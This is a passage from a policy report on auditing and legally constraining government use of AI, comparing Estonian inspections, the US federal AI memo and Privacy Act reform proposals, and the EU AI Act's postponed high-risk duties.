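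Outside inspectors can find problems that neither the supplier nor the agency reports. Estonia's Chancellor of Justice sends advisers to read surveillance files in prisons and police stations. Their latest review found most of the files in order, but officers at two police stations had put the wrong person under surveillance, and staff at one prison had read more of a prisoner's letters than a court allowed, a mistake the prison had caught itself. The advisers could find such errors because they could read individual files, not just an agency's summary.

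An auditor of government AI needs the equivalent: the exact version of the model, the instructions officials gave it, and a log of its decisions. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office is well placed to ask for these because it works for Congress, and the president cannot dismiss its head. The legal scholars writing in Lawfare raise bolder possibilities, such as government systems that automatically update congressional committees or report suspected abuses to them. They also ask whether Congress should approve each system separately. That would give legislators a veto, but a committee that had to approve thousands of routine tools, such as meeting transcribers, would have little time to examine high-stakes ones, such as a system that selects people for deportation.

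### American rules and the Privacy Act

The main US rules on government AI are in an April 2025 memo from the White House budget office. The memo classes AI as "high-impact" if officials rely on its output as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects. The agency must then monitor the system, train the staff who use it, let a person intervene, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to meet these requirements or stop using the systems that didn't meet them.

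These duties could catch a faulty benefit model before it harmed many people, but they do little to stop a president who wants to misuse one. An agency's own chief AI officer can waive them, the budget office can rewrite the memo, and national security systems are exempt. Under similar rules from the Biden administration, agencies got extra time for about 200 systems that were not ready by the December 2024 deadline. The government's inventory of AI uses contains only what agencies report about themselves, which is weak evidence that they tested their systems well.

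A statute would be harder for a president to remove. *Privacy, Trust, and Effective Government* (2026), by Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposes ten ways to strengthen the Privacy Act of 1974. It argues that the Act fails to protect people and also "hamstrings good, effective, and accountable governance" (quoted by Kimery). In September, Bloch-Wehba's *To Unmake the Surveillance State, Rethink the Privacy Act* (2026) was still calling for wider coverage and independent oversight. Both changes address known weaknesses in the Act, which leaves out many immigrants and rarely lets a court stop a whole programme. The Center for Civil Rights and Technology also wants to preserve beneficial uses of data such as the census.

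Trahan's plan includes privacy-enhancing technology, according to New America's *Rep. Trahan Publishes Blueprint for Updating the Privacy Act, Reflecting OTI's Recommendations* (2026). One such method lets two agencies find the people on both their lists without exchanging the lists. Each agency scrambles its identity numbers with a secret key, and the other agency then scrambles them again with its own key. A person on both lists ends up with the same code on each, while everyone else's identity stays hidden. This method would have suited a check for people claiming the same benefit twice, but it would not have protected the taxpayers whose addresses went to ICE, because they were the people the government wanted to match.

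Congress could also restrict what data the government collects. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Government Surveillance Reform Act* (2026) supports a bipartisan bill to close older loopholes in surveillance law and argues that this would limit AI-assisted power without restricting AI itself.

### The European Union's delayed duties

The EU's AI Act treats many AI systems used by public bodies as high-risk, including those that help decide who gets benefits or asylum, assess evidence for the police or assist judges. Developers of these systems must manage risks, check data quality, keep technical records and design the system so that people can oversee it. Public bodies must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, assign trained staff to supervise it, keep its logs and register its use. Someone significantly affected by a decision can ask what role the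 system played.

These duties would make it harder to introduce a secret scoring system like SyRI, and national governments cannot waive them as easily as an American agency can waive a memo's requirements. But the Act exempts military and national security uses, and the public cannot see the register's entries for policing and migration.

The high-risk rules have not started, so there is no evidence yet on how well they work. They were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed most of them to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to make many older systems comply. A government could therefore use an unsuitable system for years before these duties applied to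 it.

Some oversight can take place while a system is in use. Since 2020 Estonia's unemployment insurance fund has used a model called OTT to estimate a jobseeker's chance of finding work. It shows a counsellor ten factors behind the estimate, and the counsellor decides what help to offer. Staff of the Chancellor of Justice visited several offices to watch how counsellors used it. They found no violation of rights, but told the fund to explain the model more clearly on its website.

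### What safeguards cost

Some of the most useful safeguards take almost no time from the people government serves. Agencies can keep automatic logs, publish a system's purpose, record who changed a risk score, and let an auditor read a random sample of files without delaying anyone's pension. The main downside of these safeguards is political, because they make it easier to discover what officials have done.

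Estonia's bank queries show that skipping an easy safeguard can cause bigger problems later. The register opened before its rules were settled. The justice minister issued the missing regulation within about a week of the Chancellor's request, but the underlying laws were still unclear. As a result, the tax authority and the Financial Intelligence Unit lost access to bank data through the register, even for legitimate cases, until parliament changed the laws. In the autumn of 2025, the Chancellor said that a replacement bill was still unconstitutional, ERR News reported.

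Human checks take a lot of staff time, so it matters where a government uses them. Suppose a welfare office decides 10,000 claims a week, approving 9,000 and refusing 1,000. Spending 15 minutes checking each decision would take 2,500 hours, or about 70 full-time staff. Checking only the refusals would take 250 hours, or about seven staff, and the other 9,000 people could be paid without waiting. The office would miss some mistaken payments, but it could look for those afterwards in a sample, whereas a family that wrongly loses its income may not be able to wait for an appeal.

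Advance approval is hardest to justify in an emergency. During a flood, a rule that makes agencies wait 30 days before sharing addresses could leave disabled people stranded. A law could let agencies share the addresses immediately but require them to log every search and end access after 30 days unless the legislature renews it. A deportation list or a search of the voter rolls is seldom as urgent, and a delay gives people time to correct a false match before the state acts on it.
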